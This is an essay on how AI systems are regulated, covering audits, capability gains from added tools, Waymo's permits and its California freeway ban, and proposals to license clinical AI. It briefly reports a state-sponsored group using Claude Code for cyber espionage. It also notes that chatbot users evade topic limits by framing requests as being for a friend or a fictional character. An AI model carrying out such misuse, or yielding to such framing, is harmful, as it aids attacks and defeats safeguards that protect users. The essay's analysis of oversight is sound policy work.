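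Updates are a further problem, especially for licences, because a regulator has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new application. If every small correction triggered a new review, developers would put off useful fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, has begun to let manufacturers describe future updates in their first application and then make them without a new review. The arrangement does not cover use in a new setting or with a different group of patients. It suits devices with one narrow purpose, and Guha and colleagues doubt that it would work for general-purpose models.

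The most worrying evidence concerns auditors, since much of it comes from fields with far more auditing experience. A randomised trial in India found that environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they did not depend on the audited company for payment. Health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about whether to cite a major violation, though training and peer review made them more consistent. Among the hiring-software companies that advertised outside audits, HireVue appears to have tightly restricted what its auditors examined, and Pymetrics framed the questions its auditors asked.

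Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies, including accreditation of auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and the companies they audit, and an official body to supervise the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Research that Guha and colleagues cite suggests that the board's inspections have improved financial audits. Even so, the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits it inspected from 2022. AI auditors would probably not do better at first, because they would start with less experience and fewer agreed rules.

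### Abilities that arrive after the audit

An audit's conclusions about a system may no longer hold once the system is given a new tool. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish what a system can do with its current tools from what it could do with tools it can obtain. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers can still produce the right sum if it can find a calculator on the web. Likewise, a model with little skill at cyberattacks may gain some if an operator adds the manual for an attack program to its instructions. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit before a developer gives a system new tools or opens it to more people, and think that new standing instructions may also warrant one.

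This would not catch changes that other people make. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes three ways to make a system more capable without improving the underlying model. Users can let it do more computing before it answers. They can build software around it, often called scaffolding, that supplies tools or divides the work among several copies of the model. Or they can combine it with something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on software flaws.

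Adding tools or other software to a trained model, or letting it generate more text, can greatly improve its performance. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from a Chinese developer, outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a debugger and a code-browsing tool, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for cyber espionage. Such additions cost far less than training a model, and anyone can copy a good design once somebody publishes it.

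A developer or auditor therefore can't establish the most that a model could ever do. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking instead what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. Auditors can answer that question, but their answer becomes outdated as people discover better methods. Goemans and colleagues would therefore have developers watch public leaderboards and research for new methods, then retest old models. They would also give some responsibility to firms that build unusually powerful systems on other companies' models, and perhaps to cloud providers, who could look for suspicious patterns of computing. They acknowledge that monitoring customers raises serious legal and privacy problems.

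One objection is that the underlying model still limits what anyone can build on it, and that the most impressive systems have used the best models available. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want the new measures to supplement checks on models. They reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if only the best models set records. Their employer would benefit if other firms shared the responsibility, but the examples don't depend on that.

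The problem is worse for an authority worried about dangerous abilities than for one worried about weak spots. A clinic can keep using the same model, tools and settings, have an auditor test that exact combination, and allow changes only after another test. But an attacker can use a different combination from the one the auditor tested.

### Duties and promises in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk, to show that they meet requirements such as those for accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the supplier may assess its own system, although Guha and colleagues describe the process as an assessment by third parties. Outside bodies have a larger role for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need independent approval,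 such as many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the supplier had planned for the change in the original one.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The assessment applies to a system with an intended purpose, which partly avoids the difficulty of testing a model that has none. General-purpose models fall under separate rules, which require developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

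Under New York City's law on hiring tools, which is already in force, auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. This comparison answers a narrow, measurable question, but it does not show whether the tool chooses good employees.

The leading American AI developers have so far only promised outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on its first deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor for the same work. The accord carries no penalties for missing the deadline, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire,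 2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding".

The companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so they are due to choose their auditors before the control standards are ready. If the companies also pay the auditors and decide how much the auditors may see, the audits will have, from the start, the weaknesses that Guha and colleagues found in other fields.

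## Can permits limited to stated conditions work, as they do for driverless cars?

A clinic can have an auditor test one exact combination of model, tools and settings, and then use only that combination. Permits for driverless cars work similarly. The company names the roads, speeds and weather its cars can handle, and the authority allows them to drive only in those conditions.

### Should a car hold a restricted licence?

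American states license young drivers in stages. A teenager first drives under supervision, then holds a restricted licence that generally rules out driving alone at night, and later gets a full licence. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) asked whether self-driving vehicles should go through the same stages.

Graduated driver licensing suits people because practice in easy conditions prepares them for hard ones. After months of driving by day, a teenager steers and brakes without much thought and has more attention left for a dark road. A driverless car doesn't need practice to free up attention, and driving in daylight doesn't give it sensors that work at night. Sivak and Schoettle concluded that a vehicle either has the hardware and software for a situation or doesn't, and that if it doesn't, experience elsewhere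 won't help.

They nevertheless supported a restricted licence of another kind. If a manufacturer was confident that its cars could cope with everything except darkness and snow, the cars would take a test without those conditions and receive a provisional licence that excluded them. To get a full licence, the manufacturer would have to improve the sensors or software and pass an unrestricted test, whereas a teenager's restrictions end after a period of driving without serious trouble.

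Sivak and Schoettle would also test vehicles on skills that no state tests in people, such as recognising a flooded road or a fallen power line. Examiners skip these skills because all human candidates have them. Koopman describes this same gap in driving tests.

Software that learns from examples can benefit from experience in other conditions, so the claim that such experience doesn't help is too strong. A neural network trained on many cyclists in daylight will probably recognise some cyclists at dusk, because much of a cyclist's appearance stays the same. A company can also record one car's awkward encounter, train the next version of the software on it, and send that version to every car. Sivak and Schoettle knew that developers used machine learning and thought it consistent with their argument. They were right about cars whose software stays fixed while they drive, because the learning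 happens at the company and each new version is in effect a new candidate.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls its technology "highly transferable" to new environments in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to a Californian regulator. The filing gives no measurements, and Waymo was asking for permission to expand. But Waymo also says that it validates the system in each new area before driving there without a human, so it doesn't treat transfer as a substitute for testing. A good record in rain is a reason to expect a better result in snow, provided that the sensors still work there, but a regulator would still want to see results from snow.

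### How a company gets a permit, and how the state cuts it back

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. The domain can specify places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. California bases its permits for driverless services on this domain. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for these services, requires a company to declare the domain and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The company must also explain how a car recognises weather it can't handle and what it then does, such as pulling over.

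Before applying, the company has to drive at least 50,000 test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain, or a million for heavy trucks. It reports collisions, hard braking and times when a car got stuck. It also describes its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for the stated use. The department may consult outside experts on the safety case, and approves the application if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

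The test miles can expose a gross defect but not a rare one. The human drivers Waymo uses for comparison have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. A car that crashed as often would have an 82 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The rules also don't specify how many of the miles must be at night or on each type of road. Sivak and Schoettle asked how many of the 1.2 million miles that Google's cars had covered by 2015 were driven in each of these conditions. Most of the evidence about rare hazards therefore has to come from the safety case.

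A company needs a permit amendment to add a type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, to remove a weather restriction, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. An amendment requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles. New software does not need an amendment unless it brings one of these changes. The state therefore doesn't have to review every update, but the software on the road may differ from the version used for the test miles.

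The department can also shrink the domain by removing places, road types, weather conditions or hours. It can reduce the number of cars or require a human in the vehicle. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The department must lift the restriction once the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

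Waymo's permissions grew in this piecemeal way, mostly under earlier versions of the rules. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) describes Waymo's first permit to test without a driver, which covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of 65 miles an hour. Waymo received a permit for public service in 2021. In November 2025 the department extended the area to many more parts of the state, including Sacramento and San Diego. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the cars could previously operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, still had to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

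By that time Waymo's domain covered every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog. The main exclusion was widespread snow or ice on the road. A regulator can learn very little from a domain this broad about where the cars are weak.

### California takes Waymo off the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

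Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway work zones before. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such intrusions. It resumed the rides later in the year. Waymo called the latest episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with that history. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department acted because the intrusions had continued after earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

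The restriction left most of Waymo's permission in place. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it applied to the company's permits for public service and for driverless testing. The cars could still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo could test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. The company also chose to suspend freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order did not apply. The department set no date for restoring freeway access, which requires Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

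On freeways, the cars were known to have trouble only with closures and police manoeuvres, and they presumably drove well on most open stretches. But a permit that excluded only construction closures would have relied on the cars to recognise them, which they had failed to do. The department therefore excluded freeways altogether, because it could check that boundary on a map, even though this banned a good deal of driving that may have been safe.

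Permits could have narrower limits if companies were told which areas their cars should avoid. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* dates the state's latest rules to April 2026. These rules let emergency officials send a company an electronic request to clear an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars away. If road crews could reliably send such requests, the state could exclude only the closures and leave the rest of the freeway open.

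### A good average from other roads

Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026. That is 82 per cent below the human rate, and their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 94 per cent lower. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's later estimate that, over 271 million miles, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been.

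These figures come from the company, but an outside study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the Institute's results by city. The table lists them alongside Waymo's own figures.

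| City | Reduction in injury crashes, according to Waymo | Reduction in crashes, according to the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 72% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 62% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one column and its worst in the other. The two studies cover different mileage and may not count the same crashes. Waymo's result also depends on a very high human crash rate in San Francisco, about three times the rate for Los Angeles. The company reached that figure partly by giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both studies support the claim that the cars crash less than people do overall, but they disagree about where the advantage is greatest, which anyone setting limits by place would need to know.

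Neither average settles whether the cars should be allowed on freeways. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Nearly half of the injury crashes that its cars avoided were collisions with other vehicles at intersections, which freeways don't have. The reduction was 96 per cent for those collisions but only 48 per cent for front-to-rear ones. Crash statistics also omit a car that drives through a closed work site without hitting anyone. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident caused no collision or injury, but the department was worried that the next car might hit workers.

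The restriction could still do more harm than good. Some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and if Waymo's advantage holds on freeways, a few of them will be hurt in crashes that a Waymo would have avoided. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, argues that safety assessments have to account for how risk varies by region, road type and time of day. Comparing Waymo with human drivers on freeways in this way, and counting intrusions as well as crashes, would give the best evidence for or against the ban. The department didn't have that comparison, but it knew that the failure had recurred, that a remedy hadn't worked and that people were on foot beside fast traffic. Removing one type of road from the permit was a reasonable response, and milder than suspending the permit.

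### Can a permit draw a boundary around a question?

The freeway ban is enforceable because nobody has to rely on the car's judgement. A map shows which roads are freeways, satellite positioning shows where each car is, and other drivers can see an empty driver's seat. A permit for a language model might instead depend on the subject of the conversation, for example by allowing general information about medicines but forbidding advice to a particular patient. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, without saying who takes them, the question could count as either, and the next message may change which one it is.

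A filter would have to identify questions outside the permit, and it would probably be another language model with weak spots of its own. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 questions fall outside the permit, and the filter blocks 95 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the rest. It would block 950 forbidden questions and let 50 through, but it would also block 1,980 permitted ones, so about two in three refusals would be mistakes. The company could loosen the filter to please its customers, but more forbidden questions would get through.

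Unlike the weather, users will also try to get around the limits. A patient who can't get advice about their own dose can ask on behalf of a friend or a character in a novel. The developer of a general chatbot could hardly certify, as California requires of a driverless car company, that its product cannot work outside the permitted domain.

Even with a perfect filter, excluding subjects would be an imprecise way to prevent a model's failures, because they don't follow subject boundaries closely. Snow is a useful exclusion for driverless cars because it obscures the road for all of them. But a model can answer one question correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong, and no permit could describe that failure in advance. Excluding the whole subject would forbid much that the model does well. Waymo's closures raised a similar difficulty, but the regulator at least knew what the cars were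 failing at.

Some limits on a language model can be as firm as limiting a driverless car to certain types of road, if they apply to what the system is connected to and not to what people say to it. An operator can control who logs in, which records the system can open, how much money it can spend and which actions need a person's approval. Software that can submit only repeat orders for drugs on a fixed list can't order anything else, whatever users say to it. Permits for prescribing or legal work would be easier to enforce if they set limits of this kind. But these limits restrict only the system's actions, and bad advice can do harm on its own. The dangerous advice in the study by Bean and colleagues, for example, involved no tool that a permit could have disconnected.

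For advice, checking afterwards is more realistic than preventing every breach. California requires a driverless car to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. A chatbot's operator can keep whole conversations, and an auditor could sample them at random to estimate how often the system went beyond its permit. Health and legal conversations are private, so the auditor would need legal authority to read them. The auditor would also have to look for failures. Another driver filmed the Waymo car on Interstate 280, but a person who gets poor advice at home may never know it was poor.

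A restriction also works only if someone can carry it out. Waymo runs its own cars, so it could take them off freeways in several states within days. A company that runs a language model on its own computers could withdraw a feature just as fast. A developer couldn't do this for a model that anyone can download, because the copies run on other people's machines. A permit for such a model would have to bind each organisation that uses it.

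## Should clinical AI be licensed like a clinician?

Software that can only renew prescriptions from a fixed list is fairly easy to confine. Hospitals also want general-purpose models that take histories, suggest diagnoses, interpret scans and answer patients' questions. Medicine already regulates people with such mixed duties through a licence with a scope of practice, and local privileges within that scope. Two groups of American doctors and policy researchers want to extend this arrangement to AI because they think the rules for medical devices are inadequate for general-purpose models.

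### Why the medical device rules fit badly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device by its intended use, which is broadly what the manufacturer says the product is for. Most AI products reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing device. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. The count had passed 1,200 by January 2026, according to BABL AI's *Clinical AI Enters a New Phase, Stanford–Harvard Report Finds* (2026).

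The large advantage of a narrow intended use is that the agency hardly needs the correlation assumption. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. The company had tested it on about 900 patients in primary care clinics, doing the same job it would do after approval. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* describes a trial of general-purpose models on retinal images, without any adaptation to the task. Even a good result would be little evidence of how well the models do other work, and according to the paper, its findings may not apply to other kinds of image or other areas of medicine.

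A developer could in principle take a general-purpose model through the FDA once for each use, but the same model might interpret CT scans, work out doses and counsel patients, and nobody can list every use beforehand. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) describes two further difficulties raised by Bressman and colleagues. The device rules assume a fixed algorithm that the agency can review once, but developers keep changing generative models in ways that don't fit an update plan approved in advance. The rules also assume that a single manufacturer controls the product. A hospital's assistant might run on one company's model, fine-tuned by a second company and extended with plug-ins by a third, which makes it unclear which of them answers to the FDA.

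Bressman and colleagues believe that, as a result, general-purpose models in clinical use probably meet the legal definition of a device but go largely unregulated. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, worries instead about overregulation. Its *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* warns that the FDA may automatically treat broad analytical tools as devices, whatever their intended use, especially when they are part of a hospital's record software.

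### A licence built from separate competences

Bressman and colleagues model their scheme on the physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients under an agreement with a doctor. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, describes the scheme stage by stage.

The developer applies for a licence for the base model and names the competences the model is meant to have. Examiners test each competence against a minimum standard in what the proposal calls AI national board examinations. The model then works under supervision, as a doctor does in residency, at nationally accredited "implementation centers", which would be health systems with experience of AI.

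If the model does well enough, the board issues a licence with a scope of practice, which sets out which functions the model may perform, for which patients and how independently. For example, a licence might let a model interpret chest X-rays of adults if a radiologist confirms each reading, and exclude children. Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which licensed functions to allow on its wards. The committee would also track local results, and could withdraw permission for a function or switch the model off.

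Every year the developer would retest the model on each competence, using updated tests, and report how it had performed with patients. A digital licensing board would receive complaints and publish its decisions in a database. It could put a model on probation, order a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable where the licence was restricted or the function was risky, and the developer where the model did lower-risk work with more autonomy.

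Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal board run the whole framework. Alternatively, the FDA could keep the assessment before release, so that developers would not have to apply to fifty states, and state medical boards could handle oversight and discipline.

Listing uses in advance would still be difficult under this scheme, because the competences have to be defined before anyone can test them. Its advantage over the device route is that a model could start with a few functions and gain others as evidence arrived. Local committees and a complaints board would also continue to monitor the model after approval.

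### A licence that starts with the doctors' examination

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published their own proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) reproduces the proposal's opening, which links licensing to the shortage of doctors. The *JAMA* proposal mainly concerns autonomous clinical AI, meaning agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argued that helping existing doctors see more patients can't make up for tens of thousands of missing doctors, and that only systems that handle some care largely by themselves would add capacity.

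One proposed example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI model would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed adequately, it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician, and it would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

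| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | A separate test for each named competence | Human median on all three steps of the medical licensing examination, plus relevant specialty examinations |
| Supervised practice | Accredited centres | The clinic where the system will work |
| Scope | Functions, patients and degree of independence, with local privileges inside it | A defined scope in one setting |
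| Renewal | Yearly retest and performance reports | Every one or two years, with continuous monitoring |
| Authority | A federal digital board, or the FDA and state medical boards | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department |

Bergman proposes that Congress create the office by statute, fund it with developers' fees and make its certificates binding on the states. The states would still regulate scope of practice and supervision. Unlike companies that choose and pay their own auditors, developers would pay a public office and would not choose their examiner.

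The two schemes also differ in what they license. Bressman and colleagues would license a base model and leave much of the local detail to hospitals. Bergman argues that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", and in his example the office licenses a particular model for a particular clinic. His approach better accounts for how settings, tools and patients alter performance, but it would be expensive if every clinic needed its own pilot. Pilots of 300 patients at 1,000 clinics would give clinicians 300,000 cases to review, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. The profession is already short of people.

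### Which stages depend on correlated skills?

Bergman's entry examination depends on the correlation assumption more than any other part of either proposal. An AI system that reaches the human median may still lack skills that all the human candidates have. The American examination is also narrower than it used to be. Its session with actors playing patients ended permanently in January 2021, so an AI system would face only questions and simulated cases on a computer. Since 2022 the examiners have reported the first step only as pass or fail, so they would have to supply the median score on request.

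The examination would still keep out a system that knew too little medicine, though probably few of the leading models.

Testing each competence separately requires a weaker assumption, because examiners only have to believe that the dosing questions on the test represent other dosing questions. But if the board defines a competence as broadly as "managing medication", a good score may hide a weakness in one class of drug or one group of patients.

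A supervised pilot tests the system on the work itself, so for common cases it hardly depends on the assumption, but it does depend on later patients resembling those in the pilot. Bergman's pilot is run in the clinic that will use the system, whereas results from an accredited centre in Boston might not hold in rural Montana. Bressman and colleagues address this with local privileges, which let each hospital check the system on its own patients. Bergman also calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital program that predicts severe infection. Researchers in Michigan reported in 2021 that it had missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although the vendor's figures had looked good.

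Complaints and discipline do not require the board to predict performance on untested tasks, because the board acts on failures that have already happened. They are therefore the most reliable evidence of a weak spot, but they also arrive last, when a patient may already have been harmed.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, avoid the assumption more thoroughly by giving authority to one combination of task and action at a time. They distinguish five levels:

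- A0, the system provides information
- A1, it gives advice
- A2, it prepares an order that a person must approve before release
- A3, it acts within set bounds without approval for each case
- A4, it manages care and adapts as it goes

A system could hold A3 for booking blood tests and A1 for drug doses, so its success at booking would give it no authority over drugs. A document that Liu and Liu call an automation scope of practice would record each permission and its conditions, and a safety case would tie the permission to evidence from that deployment. If a condition failed, the hospital would lower or suspend the authority for that action. Liu and Liu do not treat A3 and A4 as goals, and think many tasks may properly stay at A1 or A2. They present no evidence that the scheme works. Independent researchers would have to find out whether different hospitals assign the same levels and how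 much work the scheme takes.

### One system in both schemes

High blood pressure is a realistic test case for these proposals. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, describes how AI might automate steps throughout treatment of the condition. An AI system for this work could diagnose very well but adjust doses poorly.

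Its weakness could take different forms. It might choose a wrong dose one time in ten for all patients. Or it might be wrong once in a hundred times for most patients but once in five for those with reduced kidney function, who account for one dose change in twenty. The overall error rate in the second case would be about 2 per cent.

The system would pass the medical licensing examination in either version. Suppose 15 of the 300 questions in one step concern dose adjustment, and the median candidate answers 225 questions correctly. If the system gets every dosing question wrong but 95 per cent of the other 285 right, it still scores about 271, which is above the median.

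Suppose that, under the scheme of Bressman and colleagues, the examiners set 200 dosing cases and allow at most ten errors. They might also set a separate test of 100 kidney disease cases and allow at most five errors. The pilot in either scheme covers 300 visits, 60 of which involve a change of dose. The table shows what would probably happen.

| Check | One error in ten for all patients | Errors concentrated in kidney disease |
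|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing examination | Passes | Passes |
| Test of dose adjustment | Fails about 99 times in 100 | Passes more than 99 times in 100 |
| Separate test of dosing in kidney disease | Fails about 94 times in 100 | Almost certainly fails |
| Pilot of 300 visits | System almost certain to make at least one dosing error | About an even chance of a dosing error in a kidney patient |

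Either scheme would therefore reveal a broad weakness in dosing, though Bergman's would do so later, when the system was already seeing patients. Both would miss the narrow weakness unless someone tested kidney disease separately. The pilot would include only about three dose changes for kidney patients. Reviewers would need 14 such changes, or roughly 1,400 visits, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong dose, and they would also have to recognise the error.

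Bergman and colleagues' proposal could close much of this gap. They want specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residencies to help set the benchmarks, and these groups could add a dosing test to the general examination, which would make the schemes much alike.

Limiting a system's scope of practice may protect patients even from a weakness nobody has found. In Bergman's example, the system can't prescribe without a clinician, so the clinician has a chance to reject each wrong dose. But a rural centre without doctors would have to find that clinician elsewhere, and the scheme would then add less of the capacity it was meant to provide. Bressman and colleagues could use a finer limit, such as letting the system adjust doses by itself except in patients with reduced kidney function, but the board would have to know about the weakness to set that limit.

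Local monitoring would expose the narrow weakness in some places before others. At a hospital with a large kidney unit, where half the dose changes might be for kidney patients, the system would be wrong more than one time in ten. An AI committee there should notice within weeks. At an ordinary clinic, the error rate would be about one in fifty, which might look no worse than the doctors' own. Unless the hospital's committee told the licensing board, and the board told everyone else, the clinic would go on using the system.

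### Who would run it, and is it really a licence?

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) discuss the proposal by Bressman and colleagues in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They call the idea "a clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility. They think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, and that a central regulator will still have to assess a general model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. Bressman and colleagues can accept this, since they would leave that assessment to the FDA.

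Rittenberg and colleagues also doubt that a system of medical boards could develop the expertise AI requires. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes an early effort by the boards, a group formed in May to write a report and recommendations or model guidelines for regulating AI in medical practice. But guidelines would not give fifty boards the staff to design benchmarks or examine a model, which is a good argument for doing the technical work once, in a federal office.

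They call responsibility for errors a "thorny question", and tying liability to autonomy only partly answers it. If the imaginary blood-pressure system held a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the clinic would be liable for a wrong dose that the clinician failed to stop. Yet the developer, with records from many clinics, would be best placed to notice the pattern in kidney patients. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* proposes a similar scale but bases liability on how far a system operates without meaningful review, because fluent text can make an error hard for a clinician to spot.

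Rittenberg and colleagues overstate the analogy with people when their editorial compares a model's errors to human ones, such as gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement. Some model errors do resemble these, but models also get questions wrong that are nearly identical to ones they can answer, which a doctor would rarely do. A licensing board that expected only human-like errors would write tests that miss these failures.

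Other critics object to the word "licence". The American Medical Association (AMA) announced in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that it had adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. *Resolution 1 (A-26)*, submitted to the AMA in March 2026, sought model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Public Citizen, a consumer group, argues that no AI system takes on a professional's ethical duties, and that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent responsibility.

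These objections are strongest against a licence that treats AI as a new kind of practitioner. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, distinguishes this from a licence for a function. A model state bill would license a company as a provider of AI care. The AMA's October 2026 framework also uses the term licensure, but only for "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". Bihorac is concerned that a board can question a doctor about a decision and discipline them for it, whereas a licensed company can be fined for a decision that software made.

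Like Bergman, Bressman and colleagues mostly describe a licence for functions, even though they refer to residencies and board examinations. Such a licence does not require the software to have professional duties, but it loses an incentive that medical boards rely on, because a doctor who fears losing a licence has a reason to take care with every patient. With AI, that pressure can act only on the developer, the hospital and the supervising clinicians, so liability rules have to provide more of the incentive to take care.

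### Who tests the rare cases?

Some common blood-pressure drugs, including thiazide diuretics, can raise lithium, a psychiatric medicine, to toxic levels. If one patient in a thousand takes lithium, a pilot with 300 patients has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A general examination may have one question on this interaction or none. There are thousands of such combinations, and neither proposal makes anyone responsible for testing the AI on them.

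A central examiner could write artificial cases, much as flight examiners use simulators. A hundred invented patients on lithium would cost little once a pharmacist had checked the answers, and every developer could take the same test. The examiner would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. This approach works for dangers that pharmacists already know about, but not for failures that nobody thinks to test for because no person would make them.

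Bergman's system is supposed to hand over cases that look serious, but this depends on its own judgement, which may be worst in those cases. A simple program could handle known dangers without using the model, for example by checking the medication list and sending every patient on lithium to a pharmacist. The best protection against unknown dangers is probably a narrow scope at the start, so that rare cases turn up while a clinician is still checking each decision.

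### What happens when the model changes?

A doctor's licence can last for years because doctors change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight. Bressman and colleagues criticise the device rules for reviewing a product only once, but their yearly retest would leave a similar gap if the model changed every three months, because three of the four versions in a year could reach patients without being tested under the scheme. Bergman's licence, renewed every one or two years, has the same problem unless monitoring detects the change.

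A licence could instead name the exact version of the model, along with its instructions and tools. Developers would run the competence tests on each new version before release, which is quick if a computer can mark the answers. Passing again would not be enough, because a system whose error rate had risen from 2 to 4 per cent would still pass the 200-case dosing test, with ten errors or fewer, about four times in five. The licensing board would learn more by giving the old and new versions the same cases and having a pharmacist review every answer that changed.

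Tests on stored cases don't show how clinicians will react to a new version. A hospital might therefore run it in the background for a few weeks and compare its recommendations with the old version's before anyone acted on them. That would delay improvements as well as faults. If the new version fixed the dosing problem in kidney patients, those patients would be left with the worse system during the check, so a board would need a faster route for urgent repairs. Developers would also have to keep the old version running until the check was complete, which they don't always do.

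### One fault in every copy

Medical licensing assumes that practitioners fail independently of one another. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 1,000 patients a year, and one doctor in fifty has a weakness that leads to a wrong dose for 5 per cent of their patients. Those 20 doctors will give 1,000 wrong doses between them. Now suppose that one AI model treats all one million patients, and that it has a one-in-fifty chance of having the same weakness. The expected number of wrong doses is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 50,000.

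A patient who gets a second opinion from another doctor has a good chance of avoiding the first doctor's mistake. A second opinion from another copy of the same model offers much less protection, and even a different company's model may fail on the same case.

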